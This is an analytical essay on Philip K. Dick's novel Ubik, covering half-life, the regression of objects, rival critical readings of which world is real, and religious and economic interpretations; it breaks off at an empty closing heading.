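# Philip K. Dick's Ubik and the idea of a simulated, decaying reality

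## The story and the rules of its world

*Ubik* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick. Doubleday published it in 1969, and Gollancz reprinted it in Dick's *Five Great Novels* (2004). It is set in an imagined 1992 with colonies on Mars, telepaths for hire and apartment doors that charge five cents to open. The main character, Joe Chip, is a technician who is always short of money. After an explosion on the Moon, the world around Chip and a group of colleagues goes back in time by more than fifty years in a few days, and they die one after another. They come to believe that the explosion killed them and that they now lie in cold storage, sharing something like a dream. Ubik, which comes in a spray can, keeps that dream from decaying for a while.

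### Half-life and the moratorium

Glen Runciter owns a New York firm that sells protection from snooping by telepaths and "precogs", people who foresee the future. Most of the important ones work for Ray Hollis. Runciter rents out inertials, people whose own talent cancels those powers. When Hollis's best telepath vanishes in June 1992, the latest of many, Runciter flies to Zürich to ask his wife Ella for advice. She died at about twenty and still helps run the firm.

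Ella is in half-life, the limited and fading consciousness of a dead person in cold storage. Her body lies in a transparent casket inside a freezing envelope, the cold-pac, at a business called a moratorium. Relatives hand in a numbered claim-check, and staff cart the casket to a lounge. An amplifier picks up what remains of her brain's activity through the "protophason", a signal Dick invented. The visitor listens through an earphone and speaks into a microphone, while Ella's face never moves.

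Half-life is limited, and every waking session uses some of it up. A sheet attached to each casket shows how much remains, which for one old lady is fifteen days. Runciter therefore seldom visits Ella and tells himself that this is for her good. Herbert Schoenheit von Vogelsang, who owns the moratorium, daydreams about having his heirs wake him for one day each century, a plan that makes sense only if half-life is used up mainly while a person is awake.

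Between visits the dead dream, and their dreams mix. Ella tells Runciter that she and the people around her seem to be "progressively growing together"; in some of her dreams she is a little boy, or an old woman with varicose veins. Midway through the conversation, Jory, a boy who died at fifteen and whose casket stands next to hers, takes over the line. Von Vogelsang compares the two of them to radio stations on nearly the same frequency, one broadcasting at five hundred watts and the other at five thousand. For a higher monthly fee he can move Ella to an isolated chamber with Teflon-coated walls, but he warns that she may dislike it. He explains that moratoriums place the caskets close together on purpose, because half-lifers wander through one another's minds and get something out of it, but Runciter cuts him off before he can say what. By the end of the second chapter, the reader knows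 that neighbouring minds can mix and that a strong one can crowd out a weak one, and the rest of the plot depends on both facts.

Dick had already used half-life in his 1964 novella "What the Dead Men Say", where it gives a dead person about a year of waking time, spread over a much longer period. The dead man is Louis Sarapis, a powerful businessman. Technicians detect activity in his brain but cannot reach him, and soon his voice is coming out of telephones and television sets. *Ubik* reuses the failed revival and the voice on the hotel telephone, and briefly mentions a psychic called Sarapis. The novella ends with a worldly explanation, a political plot involving a transmitter in space and Sarapis's disturbed granddaughter, who says that she has "eaten" him. In *Ubik*, Dick dropped the plot and made Jory the one who eats the dead. He also added a whole world in which the dead live together,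 which makes *Ubik* a different kind of story.

### The trap on the Moon

Back in New York, a client's agent wants inertials sent at once to a secret site on the Moon, without the usual measurements. Runciter has nearly forty of them sitting idle and accepts. He chooses eleven and goes with them, bringing Joe Chip, whose job is to measure psychic fields.

One of the eleven is a new recruit, Pat Conley, who can change the past by thinking about it. She demonstrates this in Runciter's office by moving everyone into a history in which she is Chip's wife and the firm never won the contract, then moves them back but keeps the wedding ring. Chip has already marked her test sheet with two underlined crosses, the firm's private code for someone dangerous, but told her they meant "hire her."

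On the Moon, Chip's instruments detect no hostile psychic field. The client, Stanton Mick, is a bomb in human shape, which floats to the ceiling and explodes. Runciter seems to be the only one fatally injured. The others drag him into the cold-pac on their ship and fly to Zürich, puzzled that nobody tries to stop them. The moratorium's technicians get only a hum from him. By the next morning their equipment registers ordinary brain activity, but they still cannot make contact.

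Everything the group experiences after the explosion takes place in what may be called the half-life world. The outer world is the one Runciter later says he is speaking from. At first, no one in the group, including Chip, suspects a difference between the two worlds.

The first death comes that night. The victim is Wendy Wright, an inertial whom Chip had hoped to see at his hotel. In the morning her body is in the closet of his room, dried out and weighing a few pounds. Von Vogelsang thinks it looks centuries old. Al Hammond, the most level-headed of the group, dies a day later in the men's room at the New York office. The victims become cold and very tired, feel a strong need to be alone, and then wither.

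### How things regress

Objects change in small ways at first. On the flight from the Moon, a cigarette crumbles in Chip's fingers. The ship's telephone directory is two years out of date, although the ship is less than two years old. In Zürich, the cream has clotted and mould covers the coffee. A pay telephone rejects a quarter because it is a forty-year-old American coin, long since withdrawn from circulation.

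Simple ageing could explain most of this, but not the tape recorder that Hammond buys new in a Baltimore supermarket. The firm's repairman finds it worn out and its design forty years obsolete, with rubber belts that no manufacturer still uses. Wear could not have added belts to a machine built without them. Hammond sees this immediately and says that they are dealing with something other than decay.

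From then on objects turn into older versions of themselves, a process best called regression. When Chip calls the office lift, Hammond sees an open brass cage with an operator on a stool, from around 1910. Chip, standing beside him, sees the usual lift, and after a moment so does Hammond. Chip then goes home to an apartment that has regressed almost completely:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Television set | Wooden AM radio |
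| Polyphonic sound system | Wind-up Victrola |
| Video telephone | Upright telephone with no dial |
| Moving ramp | Concrete stairs |
| Waste-disposal unit | Nothing |

The machine that printed Joe Chip's news to order has vanished too, but a fresh newspaper dated 12 September 1939 lies on the sofa. The front door still charges five cents to open.

Chip finds a 1939 LaSalle at the kerb and drives it to the airfield to charter a plane. The officials there think his money is fake, so he offers the car instead. By the time a pilot comes out to inspect it, it has become a 1929 Ford. The pilot sees the Ford too, so Chip is not hallucinating it alone. Single objects slip further back in time, but the surroundings as a whole stay fairly steady at 1939. Goods are also fresh again. Late in the story Runciter offers Chip a good cigarette, bought downstairs, and says they are well past the stage of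 stale ones.

In chapter 10, Chip wonders why a television set should turn into a radio. Nobody had built the set out of a radio, so if it were merely coming apart, it ought to have become a pile of metal and plastic. He decides that regression has "weirdly verified" Plato, the Greek philosopher who held that general kinds, or forms, are more real than the particular things that belong to them. Chip thinks the form *television set* is a template laid over the earlier form *radio*, like one frame of a film following another. When the latest template fails, the one beneath it reappears: "The past is latent, is submerged, but still there." He extends the idea to Wendy, reasoning that a living person passes through a series of forms and that she withered because her last one wore off and no new one replaced it.

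This is a loose reading of Plato, whose forms are timeless and do not replace one another as product models do. Chip says only "perhaps", but Dick later took the idea more seriously. In a passage from his private notes, which a blog reposted as *source of ubik is ubik* (2012), he treats Plato's theory as the novel's actual explanation of the reversion and says he is still baffled to have met the same regression in an experience of his own in March 1974. Chip's theory explains what a thing turns into but not what causes the change. Some years after the novel came out, Dick proposed a cause in *The Exegesis of Philip K. Dick*. He wrote that the force that drives time forward has stopped in the novel, so that "Forms regress" and cooling goes on unchecked.

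### Runciter's messages and the spray can

The group notices a second process besides decay. At a meeting in New York, Pat Conley and another inertial, Don Denny, distinguish the two. Some things wear out, go out of date and disappear, while others that never existed before appear, all of them having to do with Runciter. Denny calls these new things "manifestations of Runciter".

Traces of Runciter appear in odd places. Chip picks up his hotel telephone and hears Runciter talking about lawsuits, but Runciter doesn't seem to hear him. Runciter's head is on a fifty-cent piece and on banknotes, and shops accept the money. An advertisement on a matchfolder describes him as frozen in cold-pac and doing well selling shoes. Hammond and Chip pick a city at random, then a supermarket, then a carton of cigarettes, and inside the carton they find a note in Runciter's handwriting saying he is sorry about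 Wendy.

The bluntest message is on the wall of the men's room where Hammond dies: "I'm the one that's alive. You're all dead." Hammond believes it and reasons that the bomb killed the group but spared Runciter, who is now trying to reach them in half-life, as they thought they were trying to reach him. But within minutes the television news reports that Runciter is dead and lying in state in Des Moines, Iowa. Then the set changes channel by itself and Runciter appears in a commercial, claiming to have recorded it before his death.

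In the commercial, which is for Ubik, Runciter explains that many half-lifers see their world deteriorate in this way. Their surroundings are left over from life and have nothing to support them, and the deterioration is worse when several people's memories have fused. Ubik reverses the process. A housewife demonstrates this by spraying an antique refrigerator, which becomes a modern one with six doors and a coin slot.

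Getting Ubik is harder, because it regresses too. The free sample reaches Chip's mailbox as a jar of Ubik Liver and Kidney Balm. At the airfield it has become a hand-made flask of Elixir of Ubique, a nineteenth-century patent medicine. In Des Moines a druggist offers it as a powder in a leaded tin for forty dollars, which Chip does not have.

Chip is close to death when a working can finally reaches him, and one long spraying ends the cold and exhaustion at once. The novel later gives a technical explanation, which the critic Peter Fitting (1975) quotes at length in an essay also titled *Ubik*. The can is a "portable negative ionizer". It slows down particles in the air that would otherwise cancel the signal from a frozen brain, and the half-lifer feels the stronger signal as vitality and warmth. Fitting reads the passage as a parody of scientific jargon, and this is hard to dispute because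 Dick invented the particles. The effect is described only as lasting "for a specific time", and Chip begins to fail again not long afterwards.

### Des Moines, Jory and the coins

Chip gets to Des Moines, Runciter's home town, by trading the flask to the pilot of an old biplane, who wants the gold flakes in it. Nine of the inertials are already there for the funeral. The coffin holds a shrivelled heap like the one in the hotel closet. Edie Dorn, one of the nine, slips away from the group and dies, and Fred Zafsky goes missing.

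A policeman stops Chip's car and writes him a ticket. The ticket has a warning in Runciter's handwriting that breaks off after Pat Conley's name, and the label on the druggist's tin completes the sentence. Pat has said that she tried hard to use her talent after the explosion and it no longer worked, but according to the label she never tried. Chip accuses her of dragging the group into the past and killing them for Hollis, and she does not deny it. She strolls beside him while he hauls himself up the hotel stairs, his coat tearing like paper, towards a room where he can lie down alone. When he gets there, Runciter is sitting in the room with a can of Ubik.

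Runciter confirms the message on the wall that the group is dead and he is alive. He also wrongly blames Pat. Jory, the boy from the neighbouring casket, now reveals himself to Chip. He has consumed the others, including Pat, to prolong his own half-life, and he constructed the Des Moines of 1939. Ubik temporarily protects Chip from him.

As the protection fades, Chip meets Ella Runciter. She tells him that she and other half-lifers developed Ubik as a defence against Jory, and she gives him a certificate for a lifetime's supply. Ella expects to leave half-life soon and be reborn, and she wants Chip to replace her as her husband's adviser. Getting rid of Jory would not make the half-lifers safe, since others like him can arise wherever moratoriums store people together. Merion West quotes Ella's line, "This battle goes on wherever you have half-lifers." Chip still has to find a can that has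 not regressed, and a young woman from the future, whom he has somehow summoned, brings him one.

The last chapter returns to Runciter in the outer world. On his way out of the moratorium, he looks at the money in his pocket and finds Joe Chip's face on the coins and notes, just as Chip's group had once found Runciter's. The book ends with the line "This was just the beginning," without explaining the money.

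## Which world in the novel is real

Until the last chapter, the answer in *Ubik* seems to be that the outer world is real and the half-life world is a dream that dead people share inside it. Chip takes most of the book to reach this explanation, and he and his colleagues go through three others first.

### What Chip thinks has happened

Runciter probably did not record his messages before he died, although he claims in the television commercial that he did. The note in the cigarette carton says he is sorry about Wendy, who died after the explosion. Only someone who could see the future could have written that note in advance and hidden it in a carton that Hammond and Chip would later pick at random. A precog could have done this, but just before leaving for the Moon, Runciter says he wishes the firm had one. He also presumably would have stayed at home if he had known about the bomb.

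Another idea, that Runciter is in half-life and trying to contact the group, fits only some of the evidence. The group put him in cold-pac themselves, and the matchfolder describes him as frozen. But a half-lifer normally needs an amplifier just to be heard, and the moratorium's rules give him no way to put his head on a coin. His being in half-life also wouldn't explain why other people's cigarettes go stale.

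The suspicion that Pat Conley is behind it all lasts longest, because the reader has already watched her do something similar. During a meeting at his office, Runciter is suddenly outside a rare-coin shop on Fifth Avenue. He is wondering whether to buy a gold dollar for a collection he does not have, and he remembers retiring after a heart attack. Moments later he is back in the office, in the history where Pat is Chip's wife. After the bomb, Chip asks Pat whether she can undo it, and she says too much time has passed. When Wendy accuses her of feeling no responsibility for Runciter's death, Pat laughs. The messages on the traffic ticket and the druggist's tin accuse her, and on the hotel stairs she does not deny it.

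The changes after the explosion work differently from Pat's. When she changes the past, people's memories change with it, and Chip feels his own fading within minutes. In the half-life world, everyone still remembers 1992 while the objects around them regress one at a time. Chip also asks Runciter why Hollis and Pat would go to so much trouble when they could have just killed the group. Jory then admits to eating Pat along with the others, which rules her out as the cause.

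The remaining explanation is the one written on the men's room wall, that the group is dead and Runciter is alive. It accounts for far more of the evidence than the other three, including several details from the first hour that Chip notices and explains away. A bomb goes off in a closed room and apparently kills only one of thirteen people. The lift still works, and nobody guards the ship. Wendy shivers and says she feels old, and Chip has been cold and sluggish since the blast. Later victims have the same symptoms just before they die. The news report that Runciter is lying in state is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the broadcast comes from inside the half-life world.

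### Objections to the tidy reading

Critics have mostly started from this last explanation and asked whether it holds. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote *Solaris*, did the most to show how it could. In *Philip K. Dick*, Lem (1975) suggests that after the bomb the novel follows its characters into their frozen dream, whereas a realistic novel could not follow a hero past his death. When someone outside speaks to Chip, the call enters his dream without waking him, and he experiences it as a series of uncanny events.

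Lem then says he would not insist on this, because the plot cannot be made fully consistent. If all of Runciter's people died on the Moon, he asks, who took them to the moratorium? Runciter could have, if he survived, since he had a ship with cold-pac equipment and a great deal of money. One old man would have had trouble getting twelve bodies into the cold in time, and the story doesn't explain how he managed it, but nothing in it rules this out.

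His other objection is harder to meet. Pat rewrites the past before the explosion, when nobody is supposed to be dreaming, which weakens the tidy reading that the outer world is the stable one. She also has physical evidence of the changes. When Chip first tests her, she hands him a score sheet in his own writing from a present she says she has abolished, and later she keeps the wedding ring from another. Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, asks whether anyone ever gets back to the original history after her first demonstration, and nothing in the book proves that they do.

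Another clue that the outer world is unsound comes before the trip, when three of the inertials meet the same two visitors in the night, a telepath and a precog named Matt and Bill. Two of them think it was a dream, while the third insists the visit was real. Tippy Jackson hears the brothers quote *Richard III*, which she doesn't think she has ever read, and they tell her they are going to get her. At first they sound like Hollis's spies, but when Jory finally shows himself to Chip, he says he sometimes calls himself Matt and sometimes Bill. If that is true, Jory was reaching these people in New York while they were supposedly alive and an ocean away from his casket, so either they were already in half-life or a half-lifer can reach the living.

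### Does the book need to be consistent?

Some readers have concluded that Dick lost control of his plot. Lem reports that the critic George Turner called the novel a pack of conflicting absurdities and thought anyone could show this with pencil and paper. In *UBIK Two Polish Views*, the Polish columnist Olgierd Terlecki (1982) complains more rudely that he cannot tell whether anything happens here, there or somewhere else, and that the author doesn't know how to end the book. He thinks a tale of the future is a fairy tale for adults and needs a precise, logical construction. In his published reply, Lem mostly lists the scholars who had begun to take Dick seriously, which doesn't answer the complaint.

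Lem gives a better answer in his essay. He argues that inconsistency in literature can come from incompetence or from giving up one value for the sake of another. In the second case, the critic should look past the events to the principle on which the author built them. In *Ubik* and several other novels by Dick, Lem finds a world in which order, including the order of time, is decaying, and waking life splits into copies that nobody can tell apart. On this view, asking for a full explanation is like asking Kafka for an entomologist's account of how a man turns into an insect. This is a good defence of the novel's power, but it doesn't help establish who is dead, and Lem more or less admits that he prefers his account partly because a book full of meaningless contradictions would be worthless.

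Suvin, a literary scholar who co-edited the journal in which Lem's essay appeared, was not persuaded. He sees Dick's work after 1966 as a decline into "unexplainable ontological puzzles", or questions about what exists. He thinks *Ubik* is the richest novel of that period but calls it a "heroic failure". He complains that Dick explains each improbability with a bigger one. The novel does resolve some of the loose ends he lists. For instance, he asks why nobody disconnects Jory from the others, and Ella explains that Jory's family pays von Vogelsang handsomely to keep him there. The question about Pat's altered history remains open.

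Nearly fifty years later, Šešlak (2023), in *The Virtual Reality of Half-life in Philip K. Dick's Ubik*, replied to Suvin and other critics that the half-life world is a virtual reality with coherent rules. Šešlak uses the literary theorist Lubomír Doležel's distinction between natural fictional worlds, which obey the laws of our own, and supernatural ones, which break them. Doležel places dreams, hallucinations and drugged states between the two, because impossible things can happen in them but having such experiences is natural. Šešlak puts the half-life world in this middle group. Its contents come from the minds of the frozen people, it runs down as the outer world does, and special talents stop working there for everyone but Jory. Pat loses her talent for changing the past because she is outside time and has no past to change.

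This explains a good deal and shows that Turner and Terlecki gave up too soon. But it doesn't quite fit the scene in which Chip, by sheer effort, summons a young woman from the future with a can of Ubik, because that looks very much like a special talent. It also depends on a firm border between the dream and the natural world around it. Šešlak never discusses the final coins, which are the main reason to doubt that border.

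### The coins in Runciter's pocket

A moratorium attendant notices the Joe Chip money before Runciter does. When Runciter tips him with some fifty-cent pieces, the attendant frowns and asks what kind of money this is. Runciter then looks at the profile and slowly recognises it.

How much should a coin like this change anyone's mind? A worked example helps, as long as the reader takes it purely as an illustration, since the numbers are made up. Suppose Chip starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is in half-life. Suppose also that the chance of coming across a coin with his employer's head on it is 1 in 10 in half-life and 1 in a million in waking life. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, tells him to multiply each starting chance by the chance of seeing the coin:

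- In half-life: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
- In waking life: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

The first figure is about a hundred times the second, so the coin raises the chance that Chip is in half-life from remote to about 99%. But this result depends heavily on the waking-life figure. If joke coins were common enough to make that figure 1 in 10,000, the chance would drop to about 50%.

Runciter can make the same calculation, because he has found an employee's head on his money, just as Chip found his employer's. If the coin was good evidence for Chip, it is good evidence for Runciter. His starting probability should arguably be higher than 1 in 1,000, because he was also standing next to the bomb, and the reader has only his word that he survived it. Lem raises the general possibility that one of two frozen people might dream that he is alive and well and talking to the other, who had the accident.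 Suvin thinks the most inclusive explanation is that both men are in the moratorium with different degrees of control, but adds that "no explanation will explain this novel".

Fitting goes further, arguing that the arrival of the young woman with the spray can modifies the tidy reading and the coins destroy it. He thinks Dick deliberately takes away the reader's relief at having just separated reality from illusion. Fitting holds that no single interpretation of *Ubik* is satisfactory, including his own, and that the book leads readers to examine their habit of expecting one. He is right that the ending is deliberate, because it repeats the earlier coins too exactly to be an accident. But he also says that the coins show Runciter's world to be an illusion and the start of an endless series of others. That is itself an interpretation, and the coins can't support it because they are at most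 evidence about the world Runciter is in.

It is poor evidence even about what lies outside that world. Chip inferred from the coins and the regression that his surroundings were not the ordinary 1992, but he couldn't infer from them what was outside. For that he relied on the writing on the wall and then on Runciter's own account, and the last chapter gives reason to doubt Runciter. Dick makes the same distinction in *source of ubik is ubik*. Information breaks into the characters' world, he writes, and shows that "some kind of world is there, but not the one they are experiencing". An anomaly is evidence against one description of the world but doesn't supply the correct one, so a person who accepts the next description on offer may have to give that up as well.

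### Could one world leak into the other?

Runciter may still be alive, and something from half-life may have got into his pocket. Tessa Dick, who was married to Dick in the 1970s, allows for this. In 2008, she interpreted the ending to mean that nobody can be sure of anything in what we call reality. She listed several possibilities: that they are all dead and in cold-pac, that the half-life world can affect the living one, or that they are all alive and dreaming. The text offers some support for the second possibility but little for the third.

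Objects cross between worlds earlier in the novel. Pat's score sheet and ring came from histories that no longer existed, and Runciter's notes and labels entered the half-life world from outside. Jory may have crossed in the other direction when he visited the inertials as Matt and Bill. Chip has just learned that he can bring a person and a spray can from 1992, and Ella wants him to take over as Runciter's adviser. His attempts to reach Runciter might therefore appear as coins, as Runciter's attempts to reach him did.

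The calculation above left out the possibility of a leak. Suppose a leak also has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and would also produce such a coin one time in 10. Then, given the coin, half-life and a leak each have a probability of just under 50%, and an ordinary world with no leak has a probability of about half of one percent. The coin is therefore strong evidence against the ordinary world, but it doesn't favor either of the other two explanations.

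Other evidence could help decide between the two explanations. Chip's group experienced both decay and manifestations of Runciter, and the decay began within an hour of the blast. Runciter sees a manifestation of Chip but no decay. His surroundings are up to date, and he is neither cold nor tired. That favours a leak, as does the attendant's frown. Shops in the half-life world accepted the Runciter money without complaint, but in the outer world the attendant can still see that the coin is wrong. Neither point is decisive, because half-lifers notice anomalies too, and Ella has spent years in half-life with no sign that her surroundings are regressing. Later decay in Runciter's surroundings would make the case for half-life much stronger, but the novel ends too soon to show whether any occurs.

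The ending may also feel more conclusive than it is because it comes last. *PKD's 'Ubik' (1969) packed with fascinating ideas*, a review on Reviews from My Couch, compares it to an episode of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* in which the heroine keeps waking up in a psychiatric ward, where doctors tell her she has imagined her whole life. The episode ends on a shot of the ward, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the doctors are right. If the same shot had come ten minutes earlier, viewers would probably have taken it for another hallucination.

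In *Goodbye and Hello*, a later essay on Dick, Suvin (2015) distinguishes between fiction in which the characters may be unable to find out what reality is and fiction in which reality itself is in doubt. He leaves *Ubik* out of that study, apart from calling it a rich "bridge novel". The phrase suits the book, because for sixteen chapters it is a mystery with a solution, most of which Chip finds, and then the coins raise the question again. The evidence in the text slightly favours a leak but doesn't settle the question.

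### The film that Dick imagined

In 1974 the French film-maker Jean-Pierre Gorin commissioned Dick to turn *Ubik* into a screenplay. Dick finished it within a month, but Gorin never made the film, and the script was published as a book in 1985. In the foreword, Dick's friend and fellow novelist Tim Powers describes Dick's idea of making the film itself regress. The picture would lose its colour and then take on the jerky movement of the earliest cinema. Next, a frame would jam in the projector, blacken, bubble and melt, leaving only the white glare of the bulb on the screen. Finally the bulb would fail too, and the audience would be in the dark. Powers imagines them going outside and wondering what sort of antique car their keys would now fit.

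## Who or what controls the half-life world

Nobody in *Ubik* controls the half-life world completely. Jory builds the scenery and eats the people in it. Runciter sends in help from outside, which his wife Ella makes, apparently without his knowledge. The owner of the moratorium never enters the half-life world, but he takes money to keep Jory near his victims. Chip spends much of the story blaming Pat Conley, who has no control over that world.

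### Jory

In chapter 15, Jory drops his disguise. The boy is proud of his work and surprisingly open about its limits. He maintains only what his victims are likely to see, which by now is one hotel in Des Moines, the street outside and a few cars, shops and passers-by. New York and Zürich no longer exist, because none of his victims are there. Jory also made the doctor who is taking Chip's blood pressure, and he proves it by making the doctor vanish with a pop. Jory advises Chip to use the stairs, because elevators are complicated and give him trouble.

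Jory needs strength to sustain this world, and he gets it by eating other half-lifers. Each has only a little life left, so he needs a lot of them. He used to let newcomers settle in first, but now he has to eat them immediately. Chip's flight from New York forced Jory to create hundreds of miles of countryside, and he ate most of the group soon afterwards to recover. Chip later takes a taxi to look for the edge of this world, but gives up when he realises that a longer drive will only make Jory hungrier. Nobody ever checks whether the edge is where Jory says it is.

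Jory has much less control over the regression. He built a version of 1992, but it slid back to 1939 because he was too weak to hold it in place. He can speed up the process, and later, disguised as a pharmacist, he boasts of having regressed all the Ubik in the shop. But he can't stop it, and he doesn't know what Ubik is. When Chip asks why he keeps the hotel running for someone who knows it is fake, Jory says he always does it this way. He sounds more like a child with a routine than a mastermind. When he first breaks into Ella's conversation in chapter 2, he complains that no one talks to him and asks for news of a spaceship.

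### Runciter and Ella

Runciter wants his people back, partly out of loyalty and partly because his firm can't survive without them. He has told the moratorium staff to wire the group together, and he sits there with a microphone. Jory says that only words can get in from outside. That is consistent with the tickets, labels and skywriting, but less consistent with the can of Ubik in Runciter's hand.

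When Chip questions him in the hotel room, Runciter keeps changing his explanation. He says Pat caused the regression, then that it is the normal decay of half-life, then that Pat is probably the enemy after all. Finally he admits that he doesn't know what Ubik is, why it works or where it comes from. Soon afterwards, on his way to speak to Ella again, he broods about Jory feeding on her and perhaps on others, and wonders why the moratorium allows it. This is a better clue than anything he tells Chip, but he never connects it with the deaths he has just been discussing.

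Ella knows the most. She and other half-lifers spent a long time developing Ubik, but it is still scarce. She tells Chip that her motives are not noble. She detests Jory, who keeps invading her, and she wants someone to take over her job. She resists him better than most half-lifers do, but doubts that anyone can destroy him. Her help is also less dependable than it looks. The certificate she gives Chip lists two drugstores in Des Moines, but Jory is waiting in the first and promises to regress the stock in all the others. By then Ella has gone, and Chip gets a can of Ubik only after a desperate effort.

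### The moratorium's interest

Von Vogelsang says he keeps the caskets close together because half-lifers benefit from the company. In chapter 16, Ella says that Jory's family pays him a large sum every year to keep the boy among the others and "to think up plausible reasons for doing so". The benefit of company may be one of these reasons, but it may also be real, since Ella described the mingling of minds without distress. Von Vogelsang also charges extra for an isolated chamber, so he can earn money both from Jory's family and from customers who want a half-lifer kept apart.

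In the opening chapter, von Vogelsang wonders whether firms like Runciter's are rackets that invent a threat and then sell protection from it. His own business resembles such a racket, except that the threat is real. When Chip proposes moving Jory out, Ella replies that Runciter has no authority to do it and that half-lifers must fight on "our side of the glass". An attendant could stop this particular Jory in an afternoon by moving him with a handtruck, but von Vogelsang has a financial reason to leave him where he is.

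### How Chip comes to blame Pat

Chip wrongly suspects several people. When he finds an encouraging note on the flask of elixir, he decides that Runciter is playing sadistic games with the group. Later he suspects Sammy Mundo, an immature young inertial who, according to Runciter, is in a coma a quarter of a mile from the moratorium. A telepath has already scanned Mundo and found nothing. The accusation against Pat lasts longest, and Chip accepts it after he has worked out something close to the truth.

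When Pat says in the car in Des Moines that she has lost her talent, Chip concludes, correctly, that it doesn't work because this isn't really 1939 and they are all in half-life. Runciter then sends messages accusing her of lying, but he offers no evidence, and it is hard to see how he could know through a microphone whether she had tried to use her talent. Chip does wonder whether he is reading the "misguided opinion" of "a dying brain". But he shows the message to Don Denny, who quickly agrees that Pat could have undone everything. This is actually Jory, the murderer, who ate Denny before the group left New York and is posing as him. Jory later says he expected them to suspect Pat, because the regression looks like the effect of her talent, and hoped they would kill her.

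Then, on the hotel stairs, Chip says that Pat and the scout who recruited her were working for Hollis, and Pat answers, "Quite right." This contradicts her claim in the car that she had lost her talent. She may have come to believe the accusation. Jory, still posing as Denny, reports that she looked terribly surprised when it was her turn to die. He is an unreliable witness, but she did die like the rest. Patrick Burr, writing in Merion West, takes her as a reminder that people who claim to control fate are often as helpless as everyone else.

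Runciter, Jory and Pat herself all seem to confirm Chip's suspicion that Pat is responsible, but Runciter is guessing, Jory is lying and Pat doesn't know. Chip comes closest to the truth while crawling up the stairs, when he pictures his tormentor as something infantile that likes to watch, but he still identifies it as Pat.

### Ubik as God

The religious reading begins with the epigraph to the last chapter. The first sixteen chapters open with advertisements for Ubik, but the seventeenth opens with a speaker who says, "I made the suns. I made the worlds," and who claims to be the word, as in the first line of John's Gospel. The name comes from the Latin *ubique*, "everywhere", and Christians traditionally say that God is everywhere. Tessa Dick, quoted in Merion West, calls Ubik a metaphor for God. She thinks the can is only a form that people find easy to understand, and that faith in its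 promise, not the substance inside, helps them.

Fitting sets out a fuller religious reading before criticizing it. In this reading, Jory is the devil, the Runciters are agents of a life-preserving God, and Ubik is grace, God's help to people on their way to the afterlife. Chip's search for a spray can parallels Perceval's search for the Grail. Fitting objects that Ubik is a human invention, so it stands for people's own struggle against decay. A believer could answer that grace often comes through people, but that would not explain why Ubik is scarce, wears off after a few hours, and can be turned into kidney balm by Jory, who is fifteen.

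Fitting also complains that Ubik saves Chip by keeping him in an illusion and hiding the real moratorium, much as the churches have glossed over injustice by promising a better world elsewhere. This is less convincing, because Chip has already read the message on the wall by the time Runciter sprays him, and within minutes Runciter confirms that Chip is in cold-pac. Ubik prolongs his stay in a false world without deceiving him about it, and his only way out is to die.

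Tessa Dick's point about faith is hard to reconcile with the scene in which Jory, disguised as Denny, sprays himself because Chip insists. Jory doesn't believe in Ubik or understand it, yet it removes his disguise. Her view fits the drugstore scene better, where Chip focuses all his need on a jar of balm and a woman arrives with a working can of Ubik.

Jory doesn't fully fit the role of the devil. Burr argues that he isn't evil and is only trying to keep himself going, as all finite things do. Fitting points out that Chip defends much the same arrangement in chapter 3, when he tells Pat that telepaths prey on ordinary people and inertials prey on telepaths, and that he can't see how the system could be improved. The parallel is uncomfortable for Chip, but it excuses Jory too much, because hunger doesn't explain why Jory wanted the group to murder Pat.

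A Gnostic version suits Jory better. The Gnostics were ancient religious thinkers who held that a lesser, false god, the demiurge, rules the world we know, while the true God is far away. In *PKD's Divine Interference* (Techgnosis, 2024), an essay first posted in 1996, Erik Davis says that Dick wavered between an evil demiurge and one who is merely selfish and ignorant. Davis is discussing Dick's work in general, but Jory closely resembles the ignorant kind. Davis also notes that in several of Dick's books the characters learn that their world is false only from the odd decay of objects, and Chip's group begins to find out the same way.

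Davis links *Ubik* to the visions Dick had in early 1974, many of which centred on a vast living intelligence made of information. Dick later wrote that the true God hides in the world as rubbish, even as "beer cans in gutters", which recalls the spray can in *Ubik*. The visions came five years after the novel, so they cannot have inspired it. Davis instead treats *Ubik* as evidence that the visions came from Dick's own imagination.

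The characters mostly talk about a different religion, Tibetan Buddhism. When Ella reports a smoky red light, her husband, Glen Runciter, tells her that according to the Tibetan Book of the Dead, a guide to the passage between death and rebirth, it leads to a bad womb. He feels foolish saying so. Many chapters later, Ella tells Chip that she expects to be reborn: "At least, Glen says so." She is relying on Runciter, who has no religious convictions and is trying to comfort her.

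### Ubik as merchandise

The economic reading starts from the same epigraphs but gives more weight to the first sixteen. They advertise Ubik as a used car, a beer, a salad dressing, a bra, a breakfast cereal and a savings bank, and usually describe it as safe if taken as directed. Fitting compares Ubik to money, which Karl Marx described as a universal equivalent because it can stand in for any commodity. He calls the final epigraph a "theological super-ad". Political Theology's *Entropy as Neoliberal Governance in Ubik* identifies the god of that epigraph as the market and connects it with neoliberalism, which the essay describes as absolute faith in the market as the source of truth.

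Its best example is Chip's apartment door. The building has just refused him credit, probably for life, and he tells the door that the nickel he pays it is a tip. The door refers him to his purchase contract, which makes the fee compulsory. When he starts unscrewing the bolt with a kitchen knife, the door threatens to sue. Although he has bought his home, he must keep paying to use it. Lem sees no point in asking whether such doors are likely, because Dick uses them to introduce a strange world and to say something through it. Hughey's *The Human Remains* (2024) quotes the critic Piotr Płomiński, who thinks the bossy objects of the outer world prepare the reader for half-life, where people have even less control over their surroundings.

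The regression complicates the essay's reading of half-life as an image of life under the market, because decay removes most of the charges. When Chip's kitchen slips back to the 1930s, his coffeepot loses its coin slot, and he notices that all his remaining appliances are now free. Only the door still charges, and he expects it to outlast everything else. Ubik isn't quite merchandise either. The druggist wants forty dollars for it, but Chip pays nothing for the two cans that save him, and Ella makes her certificate free because she knows he is hopeless with money. Still, the woman who brings the second can recites a sales pitch while he is dying.

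The strongest evidence for the economic reading is the money Jory's family pays, which neither Fitting nor the Political Theology essay mentions. The payments explain why Jory is still in the building, which interpreting him as the devil or as entropy cannot explain.

Dick seems to have enjoyed the overlap between God and merchandise. A companion essay on the same site, "I Am the Brand Name", discusses a translator's mistake that turned the speaker of the epigraph into a trademark. Dick apparently found the error wonderfully apt.

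### Decay without a culprit

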